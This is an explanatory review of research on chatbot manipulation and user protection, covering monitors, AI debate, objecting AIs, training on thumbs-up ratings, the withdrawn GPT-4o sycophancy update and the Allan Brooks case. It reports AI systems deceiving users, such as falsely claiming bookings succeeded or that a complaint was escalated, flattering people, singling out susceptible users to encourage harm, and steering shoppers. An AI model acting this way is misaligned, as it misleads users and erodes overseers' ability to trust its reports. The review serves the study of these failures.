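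A monitor has to read every message, including what people tell a chatbot about their health, money and relationships. In a survey cited by *AI Watchdog*, 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. The researchers chose a model that anyone can download, so that a future version could run on the user's own device. In the experiment, it ran on a server the researchers controlled. A version for personal devices might need a smaller model that makes more mistakes.

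The monitor's operator would also have power over users. People who reported more trust in AI after the tasks had followed more of the steered recommendations and noticed less manipulation. A company could use such data to choose whom to target. It could also use the warnings to steer people, for example by flagging a competitor's recommendations but not its own. *AI Watchdog* therefore calls for independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot.

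If the chatbot's provider ran the monitor, it might have the access that made DISARM's warnings accurate, but it would have a reason not to warn users about manipulation that earned it money. An outside monitor would avoid that conflict of interest but would have to rely on the text of the conversation, unless the provider gave it the chatbot's instructions.

Both tools are still prototypes, and no independent team appears to have repeated either experiment. The watchdog ran in a mock chat window. The researchers suggest testing it next as a browser extension in people's own conversations, where manipulation would be unscripted and decisions would have real consequences. Another monitor, SHIELD, looks for manipulation by companion chatbots. It is further from such a test because its developers evaluated it only on artificial single-turn exchanges.

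## Experiments on deciding with a second AI or with other people

A monitor warns people about a chatbot but leaves them to decide alone. Other designs add another participant to the decision, such as a rival AI, an AI instructed to object, or other people. The table compares these designs with the usual arrangement, in which one person gets advice from one AI and makes the final decision.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Tested with an AI that argues for wrong answers on purpose? |
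| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI advises a person | That person | Yes |
| Two AIs argue for opposite answers | The person who hears them | Yes, since one of them always defends the wrong answer |
| An AI has to object to a recommendation or a group's view | The person or the group | Rarely, if at all |
| People discuss the question or vote | The group | Mainly after hearing two opposed AIs |

### One person with the final say

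Giving a person the final decision does not ensure that they use AI advice well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. On average, people with AI help scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

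The outcome depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, having the final say protects people least on the subjects they don't know well, where they are most likely to ask for advice.

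Newer systems show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

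Part of the shortfall comes from people rejecting good advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people want to contribute to the decision themselves and underestimate the AI's accuracy. People's tendency to reject good advice isn't enough reason to let the AI decide, because these analyses only measure performance on the task the researchers set. For example, a shopping assistant could be very good at judging books and still recommend one because its operator is paid to sell it.

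*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people who had the final say responded to an AI that deliberately argued for wrong answers. People answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each and gave a final answer. Depending on the group, the AI argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

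| AI's record | Persuaded people when they learned the correct answers | Persuaded people when they did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two records when people received no feedback, so having the final say did not help people discover that their adviser was always wrong. The AI was also more persuasive when people talked to it than when they saw only its answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

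Giving the person the final say has a weakness, because the AI influences the judgement that is supposed to keep it in check. The AI chooses which options to describe and which reasons to give, and the person decides on that basis. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, participants rated the options themselves, yet those who talked to a manipulative agent shifted towards harmful options significantly more often than those who talked to a neutral one.

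### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them.

The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system. Overseers must be able to stay aware of this tendency, particularly when the system recommends decisions for people to take. As evidence of the danger, In-Mind cites flight simulations in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions, and a study in which radiologists missed cancers after a computer had analysed the scans incorrectly.

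The awareness requirement is modest, though. Article 14 does not require overseers to catch a set share of bad recommendations, and people in the bookshop and watchdog experiments often noticed the steering but went along with it anyway. The article also does not cover most consumer chatbots, because advising someone on which book to buy is not a high-risk use.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. In general, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who has already heard the first one's opinion is a weaker check.

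### Two AIs that argue opposite sides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs defend opposite answers, and a person decides which answer is right. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose when the two AIs are equally capable.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with questions about science fiction stories. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but could not read the story. Two debaters who had the story each defended one answer, and the judge could question them for as many rounds as the judge thought worthwhile. For comparison, other sessions had a single adviser who defended one of the two answers, chosen at random, and so argued for the wrong answer half the time.

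The debaters in the main experiment were people, most of them from a university debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared. GPT-4 used less evidence from the story and often repeated quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who did better when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one.

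The advantage returned with more persuasive models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo generate 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive.

Two later experiments used real-world questions, on which people already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments and ensured that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

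| Experiment | Debaters | Without help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61.4% (adviser group), 63.2% (debate group) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% (adviser group), 41.3% (debate group) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

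In the last two experiments, a single adviser who might be wrong did not make people more accurate, but a debate did. Part of the gain that Carro and colleagues report might have occurred without the debate, because their debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. The group also finished only a little above 50%.

These experiments come closer to manipulation than most research on AI advice, because one debater is always trying to get the judge to accept something false. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges abandoned a correct answer about half the time when a single AI adviser argued against it. In a debate, they also heard the other debater defend it. Judges with mainstream views who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one in about 13% of debates, compared with 36% when they heard only a single adviser, who was right half the time.

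An opposing adviser helps mainly by supplying evidence the other leaves out. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistakes judges made with a single human adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. This fits the economic theory of competing advisers, in which neither can take back what the other has revealed.

Debate may also be more reliable than a single adviser as AI becomes more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that making a single adviser more persuasive lowered AI judges' accuracy, while making both debaters more persuasive raised it. However, Carro and colleagues found that AI judges often respond to debate differently from people.

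The set-up is artificial because the judge knows that there are two possible answers and that one debater is defending the wrong one. A shopper comparing five books has no such guarantee. The shop also has little reason to provide a second AI to argue against its own chatbot, so users would have to bring their own and give it access to the same products.

### Why judges need quotations they can check

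In the experiments with stories, judges could rely on the arguments and on a software check that marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot, and a judge who had never seen the story could not tell which version was real.

Khan and colleagues also varied what the debaters could submit, again with an AI as the judge. The judge was least accurate when the debaters could only argue, most accurate when they could only quote, and in between when they could do both. Free argument therefore seems to have helped the debater who was wrong.

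For a shopping assistant, the equivalent would be a tool that checks quoted prices and specifications against the manufacturer's page. A real quotation can still mislead by leaving out the next line, so the opponent needs access to the same source. Judges also need patience. In a quarter of the mistaken judgements after human debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

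### When several AIs agree

Asking another chatbot is easier than arranging a debate, but it offers less protection. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether film reviews were positive, with help from an AI that made mistakes but was not set up to mislead them. When a second opinion always appeared next to the AI's answer, people accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. The results differed little whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI.

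In a further experiment, people could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked relied less on the AI's wrong advice, and in one version they did so without rejecting more of its correct advice. But people who ask may be more careful to begin with, and Lu and colleagues saw this benefit only where the second opinion usually agreed with the AI.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time, on tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. People were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further improvement. When the AIs largely agreed, people followed them too readily. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

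Agreement among AIs should count for less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three AIs are each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.3³ = 2.7%, so when they agree, they are right 34.3/(34.3 + 2.7) = 93% of the time. If they are copies of one model that always answer alike, they are right only 70% of the time when they agree. A user who sees three matching answers can't tell from the answers alone which case applies.

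Tsuchiya and Baba chose AIs whose predictions differed, so their panels probably made fewer shared errors than chatbots trained on similar data would. Carro and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of different models. In panels made up of one model, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this could be due to chance. Judges in the minority on one-model panels also gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% against 8.6%), while those on mixed panels gave up wrong answers more often. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

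AI advisers with the same owner could mislead users more than advisers that share an error. Three assistants instructed to sell the same book would agree every time, and their different names and writing styles would make the agreement look independent. None of these experiments gave several advisers the same hidden aim.

### An AI that has to object

If one dissenter can weaken a majority's influence, a designer could deliberately add one. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the objection. People dislike the role because it can make them unpopular, but this matters less for a chatbot.

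In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested a second AI that raised objections in groups receiving recommendations from an AI. Some versions challenged the recommendation and others challenged the group's majority opinion. The versions that challenged the recommendation showed potential to help groups rely on the first AI more appropriately, and the objectors generally did not add much to people's workload. The AI giving the recommendations made mistakes but was not designed to steer anyone.

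An AI that raises objections may also support people who already have doubts. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another junior member thought that if the outcome was the same either way, it was better to save energy and decide without the AI. These interview comments do not show that the groups made better decisions.

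An AI assigned to raise objections can have considerable influence over a group's decision. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes the instructions for an AI that challenges a group choosing between job applicants. The AI must identify the current favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for that rival in no more than 75 words. It may not invent facts or say which qualities matter most. These limits are sensible, but the AI can still choose which rival to support. An operator who wanted a particular applicant to win could have the AI promote that person whenever someone else was ahead, using only true statements.

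The instructions also forbid the AI to mention what type of intervention it is making. Group members who read only its message might therefore mistake a routine objection for a sincere assessment. A safer design would label the role and choose the rival candidate at random, or argue for each serious candidate in turn. It would also need a test in which the group's first choice was right, because an AI that always objects will sometimes talk people out of a good decision.

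### Groups that discuss or vote

Other people can notice what one person missed, but they can also pressure that person to agree. In Solomon Asch's experiments, which Tsuchiya and Baba describe, people judged something they could plainly see after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. On average, they went along with the group in 37% of the trials.

Carro and colleagues tested whether group discussion after an AI debate improves accuracy. Groups of two to four people read a debate, answered individually, and then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the discussion, so the discussion did not measurably improve accuracy.

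The researchers also calculated how groups would have done by voting without discussion. Group votes weighted by each person's confidence were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. Carro and colleagues rank this as the best method, but most of the improvement probably came from the debate itself, since individuals in the pooled data scored 61.3% after it. Still, voting takes less time than a discussion and does not let a confident speaker win over the rest.

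Trials in which a group faces an AI with a hidden aim appear to be rare. Related work includes *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), which varied the share of AI agents in groups from none to 75% while people tried to agree on descriptions of abstract shapes. But nobody in that task stood to lose from agreeing on one description instead of another.

Until researchers run such trials, the best guide is the general point about independence. Four friends who have each consulted the same manipulative chatbot may share its influence, and their agreement would then be weak evidence. A friend who has not talked to it can judge the decision without having heard its arguments. This helps only if the person asks the friend before passing on the chatbot's reasons, or at least also describes the options the chatbot left out.

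### Losing the skill to judge alone

All these arrangements depend on people who can still judge for themselves, and regular help from AI might weaken that ability. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people who judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks, participants went through three stages:

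1. They judged four items alone.
2. They discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged them again.
3. They judged new items alone.

The chatbot tried to persuade people of the correct answer, and the researchers had already removed the items it got wrong. With its help, people's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average. But when they then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. The decline was almost entirely in recognizing fake news.

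The results support a narrower claim than MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, which presents them as people getting worse at detecting misinformation once their chatbots were gone. At the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. People may have been tired after the long conversations, or stopped making an effort because they had just had help. Rani and colleagues acknowledge both dependence and fatigue as possible causes.

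The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom with the task could explain some of the decline. Of the 105 people recruited, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that people learned nothing lasting than that they lost a skill.

Users' failure to learn matters for protecting them from steering. This chatbot was nearly always right, so they had good reason to trust it, and they expressed agreement with it more often over the four weeks. If its operator later gave it a different aim, they would be more inclined to agree with it than when they started, and no better at checking its claims.

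The way an AI helps may affect how well people judge news without it. The chatbot's use of guiding questions was correlated with better detection of fake news when people judged alone afterwards, but with slightly worse detection while it was helping. The sample was small, and Rani and colleagues examined many conversational strategies, so some of the correlations could be due to chance. A company that measured only how well people did while using its assistant would still have a reason to choose one that simply gives the answer.

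## Evidence from deployed chatbots on user ratings and reports

Most defences against a manipulative chatbot protect only the person using them. Ratings and reports could also protect later users, because a developer that learns about a harmful behaviour can try to train it out of the model. Users have to send the feedback, the company has to keep it, people have to read it or use it in training, and the model has to change, and any of these steps can fail. Training on feedback can also backfire, because a model may learn to get good ratings by flattering or misleading users.

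### What models learn from ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already gone through safety training, and repeated three steps:

1. The model replied to messages from the simulated users.
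2. A second language model rated the replies as those users might.
3. The researchers adjusted the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

They continued until the ratings stopped rising. The table shows what happened when harmful replies could win over every simulated user.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
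| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip with a tool that failed | No mention of the failure | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and having a good experience | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly with even extreme views |

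The harmful habits emerged within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, developed them too.

Few people seeking therapy would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also tested a population in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to identify these users from clues in the information it had about them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

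To see why such a small group matters, suppose that 2 users in 100 give a thumbs-up only to encouragement, and the other 98 only to sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up and encouraging everyone gets 2, but encouraging only those 2 users and giving the rest sound advice gets all 100. Training therefore favours treating the two groups differently, however small the first one is, as long as the model can identify its members. The developer would see approval rise from 98% to 100% and could easily mistake this for an improvement.

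Williams and colleagues tried two main fixes, the first of which was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the model remained almost as harmful in the therapy conversations. But it scored better on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the fix could have given a developer false confidence. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem, since the model scored about the same after training with 2% susceptible users as it had before.

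The second fix used another language model as a judge to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the next round of training. This often reduced harmful behaviour. In the booking task, the model stopped falsely reporting successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. The judge had trouble identifying this subtler tactic as harmful. Even when the judge removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, as in the therapy task, the model could still learn harmful habits from the borderline ones that remained.

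These experiments used simulated users, so they show what training on exploitable ratings can produce, but not how many real people give such ratings. Williams and colleagues argue that the number hardly matters, because a small minority is enough to produce these effects. Their argument is convincing only if that minority is as easy to recognize in real conversations as it was in the simulation.

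### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release because it flattered users. Excessive agreement or flattery by an AI is usually called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

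OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI, the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also said the ratings probably added to the shift towards flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

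Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's other tests generally looked good too, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

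User feedback probably contributed to the flattery when OpenAI used it in training, but it also helped expose the problem when people read it. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days monitoring signals that included user feedback. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

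The episode does not isolate the effect of ratings on the flattery, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company suspected that several changes had combined to cause the flattery, but its explanation does not separate their contributions or give the size of the increase. Still, the explanation is consistent with the simulations' finding that ratings can push a model towards pleasing people.

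### Whether people notice harm when they rate

Ratings could still protect users if people marked down conversations that harmed them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic or used its data for the study. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might agree with a user that strangers were stalking them, call a user's partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sent unchanged.

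AI models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations. That would be about 76,000 conversations a day if there were 100 million daily. Milder problems were more common, especially in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

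The 0.076% figure is uncertain. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 1,500 as severe, such errors would account for most of it. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of the cases the researchers checked, but the scale has only four levels, so such mistakes are still possible. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

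To study user approval, researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so the researchers could also look back over a year.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up compared with the average |
| --- | --- |
| At least moderate potential for any of the three harms | Higher |
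| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a judgement or taken an action against their own values | Much lower |

People therefore seem to give lower ratings when they recognize harm, such as having sent a message that they later felt "wasn't me". Part of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs of such cases. False beliefs are harder to catch through ratings because most people who had adopted one went on believing it, and someone who thinks a chatbot has uncovered a conspiracy has good reason to rate the chatbot highly.

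This also limits one of OpenAI's proposed remedies. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier account of the withdrawn update, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with messages people regret the next day, but it would do less about lasting false beliefs or the changed preferences that Carroll and colleagues describe.

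Sharma and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training would reward harmful replies. Developers often train a preference model to predict which of several replies people would prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best. The replies it picked were harmful about as often as replies picked at random. This preference model therefore did not strongly encourage harmful replies, as raw ratings might have done, but it did not discourage them either. The AI that judged which replies were harmful was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect.

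### Experiments on flattering advice

Claude's users chose what to discuss and whether to leave a rating, so the higher approval could reflect the people or topics involved. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that flattery itself raises ratings. The researchers first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

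The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version endorsed what they had done about as readily as commercial chatbots do, and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers 0.46 points higher in quality, were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again, and trusted it more. Participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which means many did not recognize the flattery.

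In a separate experiment, some people were told that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person, although an AI had written all of it. People trusted the advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but flattery affected their judgement just as much.

All these comparisons were with replies that disapproved of the user. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether a chatbot appears harmful can depend on the comparison. An ordinary chatbot may look harmful compared with Reddit strangers and an AI told to condemn the user, but harmless or even helpful compared with a sympathetic spouse or brooding alone. This objection makes it harder to say how much damage chatbots do to relationships. It matters less for the ratings, because a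 developer choosing between a flattering and a critical version would still find that people prefer the flattering one.

### A complaint that did not get through

Users can describe harm in a report that they can't convey with a thumbs-down, but someone has to receive the report. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user named Allan Brooks. For nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands.

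When Brooks realized that this was false, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review. He asked whether that was true, and it answered that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had also raised one manually. Hours later, it said that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. These claims had no basis. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether the company's systems have flagged a conversation.

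Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. After some automated messages, he received a personal reply explaining how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He objected and asked for his report to go to the safety or legal team. The next reply was a general message about AI errors that suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. He sent more detail and files of excerpts, but again there was no sign that anyone had read them closely.

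According to Adler, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent to Brooks. This suggests that software could have detected a problem well before Brooks complained, but it doesn't establish that the company was running those tools on his conversations at the time, or that any employee saw a warning.

A chatbot's false promise to pass on a complaint can do more harm than having no reporting channel, because a user who thinks the company already knows may not contact it another way. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their own features and testing whether they describe those features honestly. A report button outside the conversation that sends the transcript to staff and shows the user a receipt would be more reliable, because users would not have to depend on the chatbot's claim that it had passed on their complaint.

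### Finding causes in logs and single cases

The Brooks case shows that both routes for a complaint can fail, and the transcripts show the order of events. One case cannot show how often both fail, or what Brooks would have believed without ChatGPT. Logs of many conversations can show how common a pattern is, but it is still hard to identify causes from them.

Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common among those that users rated, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released two new models. But the increase continued over several months, and users might also have become more willing to reveal personal problems. As models improved, people may also have had fewer ordinary errors to complain about, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those they rated. A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain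 the increase, because the rate of potentially harmful conversations also rose within those topics.

Companies can get better evidence by giving a new version to some users at random and comparing them with everyone else. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing the flattering update. This kind of test can show what a change causes, but OpenAI looked at ratings, preferences and usage, all of which flattery can improve. In the same test, OpenAI could have asked users a week later whether they regretted acting on the advice, or had independent reviewers check a sample of replies for flattery.

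Outsiders usually can't run such tests or check a company's analysis of its own logs. In an Anthropic pilot programme, three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies of Claude usage through a tool that protects users' privacy. This lets researchers ask questions the company might not have asked, but Anthropic still controls the data and the tool.

### Safeguards already in use

OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. There appears to be no published evaluation of whether people take the breaks or make better decisions afterwards. The same seems to be true of controls that let users delete or switch off a chatbot's memory.

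Both may help somewhat. The 2026 guide *AI and Suicide Prevention* cites OpenAI's finding that a model's safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, so stopping could interrupt a harmful one. But the guide also warns that memory can carry delusions from one conversation into the next. If the chatbot's memory is on, a user may continue where they left off after a break. A company would need to test breaks with memory on and off to find out whether this happens.

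Some policies require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a 2026 opinion paper arguing that such reminders could add to the distress of people who are already isolated. The paper's lead author, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius, doubts that reminders would help much when people deliberately seek out a chatbot for company. The paper does not report a trial, but its argument fits the finding that most people already know when they are talking to an AI.

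*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) tested controls that can alert a parent to a child's conversation, and found that the alerts covered only some dangers. Conversations about physical harm triggered them most often, and pornography and some health questions did so occasionally. Fraud, hate speech, malware and violations of privacy triggered none. The system let harmful material through less often than older models did, but it also blocked many harmless educational questions without notifying parents. Because an audit like this tests only how a safeguard handles given messages, it cannot show whether a parent who receives an alert responds in a way that helps the child.

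### Changing the model itself

A developer can also change how the model behaves, most simply by changing its instructions, so that users have less to notice or report. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in scripted conversations with teenagers, with and without an added prompt that took the user's age into account. The table shows the share of safety criteria that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed.

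| Area | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acute harm and safeguarding | 26.5% | 10.5% |
| Medical and therapeutic limits | 44.3% | 27.7% |
| Honesty about being an AI, and safe relationships | 25.3% | 2.4% |

A single prompt removed more than half of the failures in two of the three areas. In some tests, repeated requests could still undo this protection. In one script, a chatbot gave a teenager no diagnosis if they accepted its refusal, but if they kept asking, it told them by the seventh message that they had depression.

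Training can make a model refuse some kinds of persuasion almost entirely. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, FAR.AI, February 2026) reports how often models tried to persuade someone when told to, on topics such as violence and human trafficking. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried in fewer than 10% of cases, and almost never on the most extreme topics. In tests six months earlier, even the most cautious model had tried in about a quarter of cases. The researchers conclude that developers can solve this problem if they work on it.

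But Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of these requests, while its predecessor had complied with only 35%. Setting the model to reason for longer cut the rate from about 90% to about 25%. A new version can therefore undo earlier progress, and a setting users never see can change the result. The test measures only whether a model tries to persuade, because testing whether such arguments work on real people would be unethical.

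The improvement was much smaller for less extreme requests. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or argue for undermining human control of AI, while earlier models refused almost none. Commercial steering is even less extreme, and few developers would want to forbid a shop's chatbot from recommending the shop's products. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the models that steered shoppers towards sponsored books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues.
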